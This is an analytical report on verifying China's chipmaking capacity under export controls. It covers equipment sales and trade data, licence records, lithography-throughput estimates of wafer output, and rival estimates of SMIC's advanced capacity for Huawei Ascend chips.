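Applied's finance chief also gave analysts a rare estimate of the effect of US controls, saying they had shut the company out of roughly 10 per cent of the Chinese market in fiscal 2024 and more than double that in fiscal 2025. Applied lobbies on export controls and so has a motive to overstate the loss, but the estimate addresses what it would have sold without the controls, which trade figures cannot measure.

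ASML's recent results show why an analyst should convert China's share of sales into money. China accounted for 36 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2024 and 29.1 per cent in 2025. In October 2025 the company said it expected its Chinese sales to "decline significantly" in 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026* (2025). A year later its finance chief expected China to provide about 20 per cent of system sales for 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’*. China's share has fallen, but ASML's sales elsewhere have grown very fast, so the share alone doesn't show how much its sales to China have changed.

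Between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, China's share of ASML's sales of new systems fell by almost half, but the value of the systems sold there fell by about a sixth. In the 2025 quarter, ASML had total sales of €7.5 billion, including €2.0 billion from servicing and upgrading machines already in use. *ASML Q3 2025 slides*, a summary on Investing.com, puts China's share of the remaining €5.5 billion at 42 per cent, or about €2.3 billion. For the 2026 quarter, Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* gives total sales of €11.66 billion, servicing and upgrades of €3.29 billion, and a Chinese share of 23 per cent, which works out to about €1.9 billion of new systems.

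Single quarters are also erratic because the machines are so expensive. China's share had been 27 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, just before it reached 42. ASML also counts sales by delivery address, so a scanner for a South Korean company's memory plant in China appears as a Chinese sale. (Analysts can use memory distributors' revenue in a similar way when they estimate the supply of HBM.)

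An analyst can track advanced packaging through sales by Besi, a Dutch company that makes machines for placing and bonding dies. China accounted for about 27 per cent of Besi's sales in early 2025 and 45 per cent by the fourth quarter. If Chinese purchases had stayed flat, that change would have required a 40 per cent fall in Besi's total sales, so the jump is a good reason to check whether Chinese packagers are expanding. It does not establish that they are packaging more AI chips, because phone and memory makers also need bonding machines. The rise is also somewhat at odds with IAPS's judgement that Chinese packaging tools already match foreign ones.

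### Licences and confidential sales data

Equipment makers rarely publish sales by customer or by model. The best public source for both is the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a 2025 report that used non-public data from ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The five firms' sales to China were $38 billion in 2024, up 66 per cent from 2022. The committee favoured much tighter export controls, but said it had not looked for violations and did not allege any.

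A machine at a blacklisted company is weak evidence of a breach, because BIS may have licensed the sale. The committee's data show that one toolmaker asked BIS for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates between January 2021 and December 2024. BIS approved 110, denied 22 and returned 32 without action, and the other 32 were still pending. A second toolmaker made 66 requests over a similar period and received 39 approvals. The data did not identify the machines, but the committee thought they were very probably not advanced ones. An approval does not prove that the company shipped anything.

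US licence records cover only exports that need American permission, and most of ASML's do not. The committee found that ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment in 2024 to Chinese companies already on a US restricted list. The three American firms together sold them $786 million. Some of those lists limit investment or identify military ties without banning exports, so neither figure measures illegal trade.

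The customer data also show that buyers changed faster than the lists. Companies already on a list when they bought provided 29 per cent of Lam's Chinese revenue in 2023 and 7 per cent in 2024. For all companies listed by February 2025, the shares were 39 and 59 per cent, so customers that the United States listed only after the sale grew from 10 per cent of Lam's Chinese revenue to 52 per cent. The committee suggests that new firms were standing in for restricted ones, though some may simply have been building fabs at the time. In either case, an analyst who followed only the listed names would have seen Lam's sales to restricted companies fall sharply while the machines kept arriving.

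### The surge before the Dutch controls

The Netherlands agreed to restrict more equipment in January 2023, months before its licence requirement took effect on 1 September. Caines, Jeon and Quijano (2025), in *Developments in Chinese Chipmaking*, a note by Federal Reserve staff, tracked what Chinese buyers did in between. They took United Nations trade data on China's imports of chipmaking equipment, averaged them over three months and set January 2023 at 100. The monthly values are in the Federal Reserve's *Developments in Chinese Chipmaking, Accessible Data*:

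| Month in 2023 | From the Netherlands | From Japan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January | 100 | 100 |
| May | 200 | 119 |
| August | 545 | 126 |
| November | 669 | 160 |
| December | 635 | 162 |

The note describes this as a nearly sevenfold increase and attributes it to a rush to buy before the restrictions. But January was unusually weak. The Dutch index averaged about 182 in 2022, so the November peak was roughly 3.7 times the previous year's average, still a very large rise. Imports from Japan, which introduced its own controls in July, peaked only about a fifth above their 2022 average. A general boom in Chinese fab construction would probably have raised both countries' sales more evenly.

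The surge is not evidence of a breach, because most of it happened before the new licence requirement applied. The series appears to average each month with the two before it, since it ends in the last month of data. The August value of 545 would then cover June, July and August, when the requirement was not yet in force.

The November value would cover September to November, after the requirement began, but it would not show a violation either. The Dutch government could have licensed a sale, or a machine could have left the Netherlands in August and cleared Chinese customs in September. The index also includes equipment that the first Dutch rule did not cover, such as ASML's 1980i scanner. To find a breach, an analyst would need the model, export date and licence status of each machine, but the index combines everything into one value.

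The note describes the 2023 agreement as a halt to EUV sales, but the Dutch had blocked those since 2019, so the surge must have been in DUV scanners and other tools. The difference matters for verification. Caines and colleagues point out that EUV machines are hard to divert because ASML sells so few of them. DUV scanners sell in far larger numbers, and many buyers have an ordinary use for them.

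According to the House committee's data by model, Chinese orders for ASML's newer 2050i and 2100i scanners dropped to zero in 2024, which is good evidence that ASML obeyed the rule. But orders for the older 1980i, which can also make 7 nm chips, nearly tripled, so the data are poor evidence that the rule reduced China's ability to make those chips.

Buyers did not start using all these machines right away. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese chipmakers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. CSIS took this as confirmation that many tools had not yet been installed. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* also concluded that US controls had caused "rampant stockpiling" over the two years to December 2024. If buyers had only been stockpiling, later orders should have collapsed, but China was still buying nearly €2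 billion of systems a quarter from ASML in late 2026. ASML's finance chief attributed that demand to new fabs and to mainstream logic and memory chips.

Chinese fabs may rush to buy early again, because Congress has been considering the MATCH Act's ban on immersion scanners since April 2026. China accounted for 23 per cent of ASML's system sales in the third quarter, slightly above the roughly 20 per cent that the company expects for the whole year. One quarter is too little to distinguish early buying from ordinary expansion, especially since China's share varies so much.

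### From sales to capacity

Sales revenue is a poor measure of how many wafers chipmaking machines can process. In 2024 China bought 59 per cent of the lithography systems that ASML sold but provided only 36 per cent of ASML's revenue, because it could not buy the most expensive systems. In the third quarter of 2026 ASML's EUV scanners brought in about €240 million each, while its other lithography systems averaged about €41 million. To estimate wafer output, an analyst therefore needs to start with the number of scanners of each model.

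Capacity can also grow without new machines. ASML's servicing business beat its forecast by about €400 million in that quarter, largely because customers bought upgrades that make existing scanners more productive. A new scanner adds no capacity if it sits in a warehouse or if the fab lacks the etching tools to go with it.

Even a perfect sales record shows who bought a tool, but not necessarily who uses it. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC buildings joined by an overhead track that carries wafers between them. One building was on the US Entity List for its advanced work, while the other could import tools that were officially for older processes. They add that a buyer can have tools delivered to a warehouse and move them to any fab later. Shell companies can also hide the user, and neither customs data nor a toolmaker's accounts will show where a tool ends up.

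### Machines made in China

Chinese fabs' purchases of domestic tools leave no import record, and they are growing. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, reports that Chinese-made tools made up about 35 per cent of the equipment installed in Chinese fabs in 2025, up from 25 per cent a year earlier. Van Gerven (2026), in *China’s chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*, traces the figure to the China Semiconductor Industry Association, which has an interest in showing progress. He also cites reports that Beijing now approves fab expansions only if at least half of the new equipment is Chinese.

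Chinese-made tools have a smaller share of the market by value than by number. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* ("One in three machines in Chinese chip plants is 'made in China'", 2026), in the Korean newspaper ETNews, reports estimates from the Chinese research firm Jiwei that they made up 35 per cent of installations but 23 per cent of the year's spending. If both figures describe the same machines, the average Chinese tool costs a little over half as much as the average foreign one. CSIS had put the domestic share of spending at 9.6 per cent in 2023 and cited another estimate of 15 per cent.

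Growth in domestic suppliers' share of the market can make import data badly misleading. Suppose a country imports $40 billion of equipment in each of two years, while the share of its equipment spending that goes to domestic suppliers rises from 10 to 23 per cent. Total spending is imports divided by the foreign share, so it rises 17 per cent, from $44 billion (40 ÷ 0.90) to $52 billion (40 ÷ 0.77), even though imports are flat.

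Chinese toolmakers' accounts fill part of the gap. Naura, the broadest supplier, had revenue of 27.1 billion yuan (about $4 billion) in the first nine months of 2025, and AMEC, which specialises in etching, had 12.4 billion yuan in the full year. Analysts have to subtract revenue from unrelated business, such as batteries and solar equipment, which industry sources told CSIS made up about 18 per cent of Naura's revenue. Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries and the lithography firm SMEE publish no comparable accounts, so the data leave out some of the companies that matter most for Ascend production.

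Chinese toolmakers' progress varies greatly by type of tool. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) puts Chinese firms' shares of the world market in 2025 at 12.6 per cent for polishing tools, 10.2 per cent for etching and cleaning, 9.8 per cent for deposition and 0.2 per cent for lithography. Chinese firms lost share that year in every major category of assembly, testing and packaging tools, which is consistent with Besi's growing sales to China. Within China, the market research firm Yole Group puts the domestic share above 30 per cent for deposition, etching and polishing but only around 12 per cent for inspection tools and ion implanters. A count of all domestic tools is therefore a poor indicator of whether a fab could do without foreign ones.

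Lithography has started to change since those figures were compiled. In July 2026 Reuters identified the maker of China's first mass-produced immersion scanners as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that had absorbed teams from SMEE and the Huawei-linked startup Yuliangsheng. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, The Standard's version of the Reuters report, cites plans for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that Aishengna had delivered the first five by the end of July and that fabs were beginning to validate them. By comparison, ASML sold 45 immersion scanners worldwide in the third quarter alone. Reuters' source said Aishengna's machine still needed testing and was far from matching ASML's. A separate Chinese EUV prototype remains years from production.

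Aishengna has no website and discloses nothing about its operations. Reuters relied on an anonymous source, company registrations and job advertisements, which revealed the firm's two state shareholders and an address it shares with Yuliangsheng. Analysts might get some warning of how many scanners it can build by tracking imports of lenses and other components, if they can tell these imports apart from spare parts for foreign machines.

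## Estimating wafer output from lithography throughput

Once an analyst knows roughly how many scanners a country has, the next step is to work out how many wafers they could process. Scanners suit this calculation because every patterned layer of a wafer goes through one, and ASML publishes how fast its models run. The formula is

wafers per year = scanners × wafers per hour × hours × availability ÷ passes per wafer

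A pass is one exposure of one wafer. The terms before the division sign give the number of passes the machines can make in a year. If one scanner exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 6,000 hours a year, it makes 1.2 million passes, which is enough for 30,000 wafers that need 40 passes each.

### Where the figures come from

The scanner count should include only machines that can print a chip's finest layers. For 7 nm chips made without EUV, those are immersion scanners. Cheaper "dry" scanners, which have no water under the lens, can print the coarser layers. ASML sold 129 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024, according to Fedasiuk and Torres, and 131 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

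A year's sales account for only some of the machines in use. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the number of DUV machines running in Chinese fabs at more than 300, without separating immersion from dry. Counts based on ASML's sales also exclude scanners from its Japanese competitor Nikon, which was shipping immersion machines for 7 nm production before that process reached the market.

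Figures for scanner speed usually come from ASML's ratings. Electronic Design's *ASML ships new immersion lithography platform* (2015) reported 275 wafers an hour for the NXT:1980Di at its launch, and ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* lists 330 for a later version. The NXT:2050i, a more precise model that the Dutch restricted earlier, is rated at 295, so speed is a poor guide to how advanced a scanner is.

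Scanner throughput ratings assume test conditions, and production can be slower. Jones (2018), in *The Impact of EUV on the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, modelled EUV scanners at 79 wafers an hour, against ASML's baseline of 125, because chipmakers needed a higher dose of light than the baseline assumed and about 110 shots per logic wafer instead of 96. The loss is probably smaller for immersion scanners, which have ample light, but extra shots slow them too. A scanner prints at most 26 × 33 mm per shot, so a large AI die that fills only part of that area requires more shots per wafer.

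Availability is the share of the year's 8,760 hours that a scanner spends exposing production wafers. Chinese fabs do not publish it. ASML advertises uptime above 97 per cent for the *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*, but uptime includes all the time the machine is fit to run, even when it is waiting for wafers from other tools, changing photomasks, processing experimental wafers or repeating exposures that failed inspection.

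ASML's *DUV lithography systems* reports that the company's latest immersion machines have processed more than 6,000 wafers in a day. A scanner that did so every day would make about 2.2 million passes a year, but few machines sustain that pace. ASML (2010) listed the scanners that had exposed a million wafers within a year, and just over 25 of them were immersion tools. Those machines were slower than today's, so a million is too low to use as a modern ceiling.

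### What multi-patterning costs in passes

The number of passes per wafer is the hardest term to find, because SMIC does not publish its process. It also depends on the kind of multi-patterning. Splitting a layer's pattern takes two exposures, or three for the tightest patterns. Spacers can double or quadruple the density of lines after a single exposure, but they produce long, unbroken lines. The chipmaker then has to cut these into separate wires, and each set of cuts needs its own photomask and pass.

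An analysis on the industry forum SemiWiki used images of opened chips to infer how SMIC prints the four finest metal layers of N+2, the process it uses for Ascend dies. The author concluded that the first two layers take four exposures each and the next two take three each. That makes 14 passes for layers that an EUV scanner could print in four. For N+3, SMIC's newer process, the author's estimate is 14 or 15. In this account, most of the passes make cuts. These are one forum author's deductions from photographs.

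Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices* cites an ASML figure of 34 lithography steps for a whole wafer at 7 nm with immersion and multi-patterning, against nine with EUV alone. ASML gave that figure before anyone was mass-producing 7 nm chips, and it had a reason to make the immersion route look laborious because it wanted to sell EUV scanners.

Jones, whose firm models the costs of chip factories, counted 83 photomasks for a 7 nm process without EUV. The two figures are compatible because Jones included the coarse layers that dry scanners can print. He also counted each exposure in a multi-patterned layer as a separate mask. When he replaced 15 of those exposures with five on an EUV scanner, the total fell to 73. Fedasiuk and Torres's "more than 80 lithography steps" is close to his 83, so an analyst who started from 80 and added two to four exposures for each critical layer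 would probably count the same exposures twice.

The calculations below use an illustrative figure of 40 immersion passes per wafer. This adds six passes to ASML's 34 to allow for less demanding layers that fabs may also print on immersion scanners.

Each lithography pass adds to the time a wafer spends in the fab, as well as using machine time. Jones estimates about a day and a half per exposure, including the processing around it, so a wafer with 83 masks takes around four months. A wafer that SMIC starts in September is therefore not finished until the next year. To compare annual production with a target or a cap, an analyst has to count wafers started between roughly one September and the next.

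### The American Enterprise Institute estimate

The best-known public calculation of this kind is the American Enterprise Institute estimate that Fedasiuk and Torres published in April 2026. They took the 129 immersion scanners that ASML sold in 2024 and assigned 70 per cent of them to China, or about 90 machines. At 275 wafers an hour without a stop, one machine makes

275 × 8,760 = 2.4 million passes a year

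and 90 machines make about 217 million. Fedasiuk and Torres concluded that these scanners could sustain "several million" 7 nm-class wafers, without stating how many passes they assumed for each. At 40 passes, the result is 5.4 million wafers a year, or about 450,000 a month.

The table changes one assumption at a time. The 60 per cent availability is illustrative, since no Chinese fab reports the real figure.

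| Assumption | Wafers per month |
| --- | --- |
| Base case: 90 scanners, 275 wafers an hour, no stops, 40 passes | 450,000 |
| 330 wafers an hour, the rating of the NXT:1980Fi | 540,000 |
| 34 passes, ASML's figure | 530,000 |
| 83 passes, as if every layer needed an immersion scanner | 220,000 |
| 76 scanners | 380,000 |
| Scanners work 60 per cent of the time | 270,000 |

The figure of 76 scanners comes from the House Select Committee's finding that China bought 59 per cent of all lithography systems ASML sold in 2024. China's share of immersion scanners may well have been higher, so 90 is still a reasonable estimate. The speed of 275 is low for these machines, most of which belong to the 1980Fi series, according to Fedasiuk and Torres. Their "theoretical ceiling" of 2.4 million passes would be 2.9 million at that model's full rating.

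The estimate ranges from about 110,000 wafers a month under all the unfavourable assumptions to about 640,000 under all the favourable ones. The number of passes accounts for more of that range than any other term, and also has the weakest sources.

### Why fabs make far fewer wafers

Even 110,000 wafers a month is well above published estimates of China's capacity for advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* reports estimates from under 20,000 wafers a month to about 50,000. Running the formula backwards helps explain the gap. At 40 passes each, 50,000 wafers a month need 24 million passes a year. That would take ten scanners running without stopping, or 17 at 60 per cent availability. China bought about five times that many in 2024.

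Most of the other scanners print something else. ASML markets the 1980Fi for mid-critical layers in advanced and mature chips, and memory makers need immersion scanners too. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that CXMT and the storage-chip maker YMTC have stockpiled enough ASML scanners for three years of expansion, so some machines may not be printing anything yet.

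Other tools can also run short before scanners do. In February 2026, SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that the company had bought some key equipment early but might not yet have bought the supporting equipment. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that the tools therefore "may not be able to form production lines this year". He did not identify the tools or say that they were for advanced chips. Dolphin Research's *SMIC (Trans): Street Too Bearish on Smartphones* (2026), a transcript of the same call, adds that SMIC had moved many purchases of core tools forward to 2025 and would complete the sets in 2026. SMIC planned to spend about $8 billion in 2026, roughly the same as in 2025, so an analyst who treated each year's equipment spending as new capacity would have dated the increase in capacity too early.

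Multi-patterning makes such shortages more likely because each extra exposure requires more deposition, etching and cleaning. In one example from imec, a Belgian research centre, patterning with single EUV exposures took roughly 80 per cent fewer process steps than patterning with immersion lithography alone. A fab without EUV may need about five times as many steps for the same patterns. Many of the tools for these steps are made by American firms, which face the strictest controls.

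### Testing the claim about Huawei's target

Huawei wants 1.6 million logic dies in 2026, and Fedasiuk and Torres write that China's existing scanners can "almost certainly" print that many. They are right about the scanners by a wide margin. Even if each wafer gave only ten working dies, a deliberately low figure, Huawei would need 160,000 wafers a year, or about 13,000 a month. Five scanners at 60 per cent availability could make the 6.4 million passes those wafers would take.

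The margin is so wide that the calculation hardly tests whether SMIC can meet the target. The same 90 scanners would appear capable of printing ten times as many wafers, which nobody expects SMIC to produce. A better argument for the claim is that 13,000 wafers a month would fit within even the lowest estimates of SMIC's capacity, if SMIC gave Huawei's AI chips priority over phone processors and other customers' orders. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. They used a model of SMIC's fabs to forecast that Ascend dies would need at most 20,000 wafers a month and that SMIC's capacity would stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025.

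Fedasiuk and Torres also predict that Huawei will package millions of these dies into AI chips in 2026. Scanner throughput alone cannot support that prediction, because the number of finished chips also depends on memory, packaging and how SMIC divides its wafers among customers. Patel and colleagues expected a memory shortage to limit Huawei's chip output in 2026 even if it had enough dies. "Almost certainly" is therefore justified for what the scanners could print, but not for how many chips Huawei would finish.

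A move to a finer process would reduce the margin. Jones counted 111 masks for a 5 nm process without EUV, 28 more than at 7 nm. If all the extra masks needed immersion scanners, the number of passes would rise from 40 to 68 and the base-case estimate would fall from 450,000 wafers a month to about 270,000. Judging by the SemiWiki analysis, SMIC's N+3 is probably a smaller step, and its main drawback is likely to be more defective dies. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) found that SMIC was making a phone processor on N+3 with DUV scanners, but expected low yields for data-centre chips on the same process.

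### What happens if servicing stops

An earlier text of the MATCH Act would have banned servicing completely, stopping software updates and spare parts as well as routine maintenance. Some spare parts are already restricted. In 2024 ASML's outgoing chief executive, Peter Wennink, told Reuters that the company could service machines in restricted Chinese fabs, but not with American parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*.

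A loss of servicing would first reduce availability in the formula, as machines waited longer for repairs, and later the number of scanners, if fabs took some apart to keep others running. Neither would quickly limit production of advanced chips, because the fleet has so much spare capacity. Availability would have to drop to 11 per cent for the output of the 90 scanners bought in 2024 to fall to 50,000 wafers a month. Chinese chipmakers could also reserve their best machines and scarcest parts for advanced chips and let output of older chips fall.

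Accuracy is a more likely weak point. ASML specifies an overlay of 1.6 nm or better for the 1980Di when one machine prints both layers on the same wafer holder, and 2.5 nm when two machines share the work. (Unlike the 1.2 nm in the launch notice, 1.6 nm is above the stricter American limit.) A scanner that has drifted out of adjustment can still expose 275 wafers an hour, but more dies will fail, and multi-patterned layers will be affected most. IO+ states, without giving a basis, that yields in Chinese fabs would degrade within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. If that is right, a servicing ban would reduce the number of working dies well before it reduced the number of wafers.

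Critics of a ban object that Chinese engineers might learn to maintain the machines themselves, and could copy them in the process. The engineers have a strong incentive to try, and they could protect Ascend production by maintaining only a small part of the fleet. An analyst measuring the effect of a ban should therefore look at advanced fabs separately, because a national average could show a steep fall in scanner availability while SMIC's 7 nm lines kept running normally.

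Upgrades, by contrast, raise the ceiling on wafer output. ASML says that customers' immersion machines become about 5 per cent more productive over 12 months on average. At that rate, a fleet of 90 scanners would gain the equivalent of four or five machines in a year, and the gain would not appear in unit sales. Restricting upgrades along with repairs would at least prevent this increase.

### Using the ceiling as a test

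A throughput ceiling can show that a fab's reported output is too high for the scanners and process it declares, but it cannot show that the fab is underreporting. Suppose a fab with six immersion scanners reports 60,000 wafers a month on a process that needs 40 passes per wafer. Six scanners, each exposing 275 wafers an hour, could complete at most about 30,000 wafers a month. Either the fab has scanners it did not mention, many of its wafers are on an older process with fewer passes, or the report is false. If the same fab reported 5,000 wafers a month, the calculation could not show whether it was hiding another 20,000.

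The ceiling is therefore most useful for checking a production cap where scanners are scarce. A country with only five immersion scanners could not make more than about 25,000 such wafers a month, so an inspector could confirm compliance with a cap of 30,000 by counting machines. Counting would not confirm China's compliance with a cap of 50,000 advanced wafers a month, because China already has enough scanners to make several times that number.

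According to SemiWiki, SMIC is publicly known to have nine newer scanners, five NXT:2000i and four NXT:2050i. Running nonstop at 275 wafers an hour each, they could make all the immersion passes for about 45,000 wafers a month. In practice, SMIC can save them for the hardest layers and use older scanners for the rest. Banning further sales of these models was therefore unlikely to reduce SMIC's existing output, even if ASML complied perfectly.

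### EUV as a yes-or-no test

EUV scanners are easier to check because the permitted number in China is zero. An analyst does not need to estimate availability or passes. One ASML EUV scanner in a Chinese fab would be strong evidence of a breach, whatever it was printing.

A single EUV scanner would matter less for the number of wafers. At the 79 wafers an hour that Jones assumed, it could make about 690,000 passes a year. His improved 7 nm process uses nine EUV passes per wafer, so the scanner could serve at most 6,400 wafers a month. *Business model and capital allocation strategy* (Dassen, 2024), a presentation by ASML's finance chief, gives a current average of 19 to 21 passes for leading-edge logic, which would reduce the figure to about 2,900. Newer EUV scanners are faster, but one would still add little to a country's total.

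Using EUV would not save much immersion time either. In Jones's process, nine EUV passes replace 23 optical ones. At 6,400 wafers a month, that would free 1.8 million optical passes a year, fewer than one immersion scanner could make in a year of running nonstop. The fab would benefit more from the better alignment, fewer etching steps and roughly three weeks less processing per wafer that EUV brings.

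The test will become harder to apply if China's own EUV prototype leads to a working production machine. Until then, a chip made in China with EUV would be evidence of a diverted ASML scanner. Afterwards, the chip could have been made on a Chinese machine that no export rule covers, so the analyst would have to identify which scanner was used.

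## Estimating capacity factory by factory

Scanner throughput sets only an upper limit on wafer output, and China's limit is several times higher than any estimate of its advanced production. An analyst can get a closer estimate by listing every fab that might make the restricted chips, estimating each one's process node and capacity in wafer starts per month, and adding up the capacity on the relevant node.

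Adding up the capacity of each fab is easy, but it is hard to get an accurate list of fabs and what they make. Suppose a dataset lists only one 7 nm fab, with a capacity of 40,000 wafers a month. If half of that capacity is still used for 14 nm chips, and the dataset omits another fab that makes 5,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, the true total for 7 nm is 25,000.

### What the fab datasets contain

Most published totals start from commercial data. SEMI, a trade association for suppliers of chipmaking equipment and materials, sells a quarterly list of the world's fabs with their location, capacity, technology and planned expansion. The research firm TechInsights sells a similar list of fabs that use 300 mm wafers. The OECD's *The chip landscape*, a paper that draws on both, found large gaps in them.

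SEMI gives each fab a single node, often the finest it can make, while TechInsights gives a range of nodes with a rough share of capacity for each. A fab that SEMI lists at 40 nm may appear in the TechInsights data as a mix of 40, 65, 90 and 130 nm. Counting all of a fab's capacity at its finest node overstates advanced capacity.

The two lists can also differ from what the chipmaker advertises. When the OECD compared them, Samsung's website listed eleven logic processes, from 3 to 180 nm. SEMI's list had five, including two that were not on the website, and TechInsights' list had eight. Neither list included the 7 nm process that Samsung advertised, so a search for Samsung's 7 nm capacity would have found nothing.

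Estimates for China can also be too low, because Chinese chipmakers have little reason to be open about their capacity and commercial datasets have sometimes added new Chinese investments only after the press reported them. The OECD concludes that China's real capacity is probably higher than its own estimate. Planned fabs should be counted separately, because many never open. A 2023 update listed an expansion by the chipmaker ams-OSRAM in Malaysia as very likely to start production, but by late 2024 the data no longer showed it opening in the near future.

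National totals from these datasets are too coarse for checking limits on AI chips. Caines and colleagues used SEMI's World Fab Forecast to estimate that China had 26 per cent of the world's wafer capacity in the third quarter of 2023, and 18 per cent of "advanced" capacity. They defined "advanced" as 6 to 27 nm, which groups Ascend's 7 nm process with 14 nm and 22 nm ones. South Korea has the largest share of this group, so the group probably includes a lot of memory capacity too. The figures for China also include foreign-owned fabs there. The shares of world capacity they give for their three groups of nodes add up to 110 per cent, so either some capacity is counted twice or one of the shares is wrong.

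### What SMIC discloses

SMIC publishes more than most Chinese chipmakers because its shares are listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai. For the second quarter of 2026, SMIC (2026) reported shipments of 2,869,495 wafers, capacity of 1,096,500 wafers a month and utilisation of 93.7 per cent. In the third quarter, it shipped about 3.03 million wafers, capacity rose to 1.116 million a month and utilisation reached 97.3 per cent, according to World Journal's *中芯Q3報喜 獲利4.2億美元年增1.2倍* ("SMIC reports a good third quarter").

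These figures are in 8-inch equivalents. SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) explains that one 12-inch (300 mm) wafer counts as 2.25 8-inch wafers, the ratio of their areas. The third-quarter capacity therefore equals 496,000 wafers of 300 mm, and an analyst who missed the conversion would put SMIC's capacity at more than twice its actual level. Some of that capacity is in 8-inch fabs. Eastland's figure of about 300,000 wafers of 300 mm a month would be 60 per cent of the total.

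SMIC's shipments also differ from its production. SMIC defines utilisation as wafers coming out of its fabs divided by estimated capacity. In the second quarter, three months at a capacity of 1,096,500 wafers a month and 93.7% utilisation gives about 3.08 million wafers, which is 213,000 more than it shipped. Unsold finished wafers probably account for part of the difference, since SMIC's inventories grew by $440 million in the quarter, and test wafers may account for more. Converted to 300 mm, the difference is about 32,000 wafers a month, which is as large as some estimates of China's entire advanced capacity, so SMIC's advanced output can't be found by subtracting one published figure from another.

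SMIC's accounts divide revenue by region, wafer size and the customer's industry, but not by node. None of the industry categories is for data centres, so it is unclear where SMIC would put revenue from Ascend dies. SMIC earned 78 per cent of its wafer revenue in the second quarter from 300 mm wafers, but it uses that size for ordinary 28 nm chips as well as 7 nm ones. The interim report lists seven research projects, and the finest process among them is 28 nm.

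According to DigiTimes, SMIC stopped reporting a separate share for its FinFET processes (the 14 nm generation and finer) in the second quarter of 2020. It dropped the whole breakdown by node from its results for the first quarter of 2022. The first omission may have had a commercial reason. In *SMIC Removes Mentions of 14nm Node*, Shilov noted that SMIC had merged 14 nm with 28 nm, and thought that 14 nm volumes were too small to be worth reporting.

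SMIC also changed how it describes itself. In May 2022 it offered processes from "0.35 micron to 14 nanometer" (SMIC, 2022). In November, a month after the American controls of October 2022, it replaced "14 nanometer" with "FinFET" (SMIC, 2022), and its 2026 results mention only wafer sizes. The controls gave SMIC a good reason to stop naming the node.

High utilisation is weak evidence about AI chip production. An advanced line of 20,000 wafers a month would be only 4 per cent of SMIC's capacity. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (Tom's Hardware) reports that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed the second-quarter surge mostly to AI-related parts other than processors, such as power-management chips and components for optical links. For the third quarter, he named power-management, specialty memory and controller chips (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more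 than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). SMIC makes most such parts on older processes.

### Why national chip statistics do not help

China's statistics bureau counts integrated circuits in pieces, and the annual total runs to hundreds of billions. A phone charger's controller and a data centre's processor each count as one circuit. If the total were 400 billion, an extra million AI chips would raise it by 0.00025 per cent, far less than the ordinary month-to-month change. The total could therefore rise by a fifth in a year when China made fewer AI chips.

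Export values can double without the number of chips coming close to doubling, because they also rise with prices. China's chip exports rose 99.1 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies report strong earnings in first 9 months*. In the same period CXMT forecast revenue more than eight times that of a year earlier, and it named sharply rising memory prices as one of the causes. Export values also exclude the Ascend chips that Huawei sells inside China.

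### Rival estimates of advanced capacity

Published estimates of China's advanced capacity around the end of 2025 differ by a factor of more than two. The lowest comes from Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, which relied on two unnamed people. The highest come from the research firm SemiAnalysis, in the forecast by Patel and colleagues and in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. An estimate from the investment bank UBS falls in between.

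| Estimate | Wafers a month | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nikkei Asia, early 2026 | Under 20,000 | China's output of "relatively advanced" chips, including 7 nm and 5 nm classes |
| Patel and colleagues, end of 2025 | 45,000 | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below |
| SemiAnalysis, 2025 | Nearly 50,000 | SMIC's advanced capacity in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing |
| UBS, as reported by Tom's Hardware, 2025 | 30,000–50,000 | China's capacity at 22/28 nm and below |

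The figures differ partly because Nikkei's sources spoke of output, while SemiAnalysis estimated capacity, which is what the lines could process if they were full. But if SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month and all of China made fewer than 20,000, SMIC's advanced lines were at most about 44 per cent full while the company as a whole was running above 90 per cent. That is possible if many of the tools were among those that Zhao warned in February could not yet form production lines.

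Differences in node coverage make the disagreement worse. UBS's category includes 22 and 28 nm, so its total should be well above SemiAnalysis's figure for 7 nm alone, but it is about the same or lower. Tom's Hardware infers that SMIC's 7 nm lines make considerably fewer wafers than UBS's total. However, the UBS sentence it quotes describes "capacity expansion" of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers in 2025 and 50,000 to 60,000 in 2026, which could mean the amount added each year. If so, UBS gave no total for 2025, and its figure does not belong in this comparison.

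The high estimates may not be independent of SMIC's plans. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that industry sources told CSIS that SMIC was targeting 50,000 wafers a month of 7 nm by the end of 2025. If SemiAnalysis drew on similar sources, the match between its estimate and that target does not confirm that SMIC reached it.
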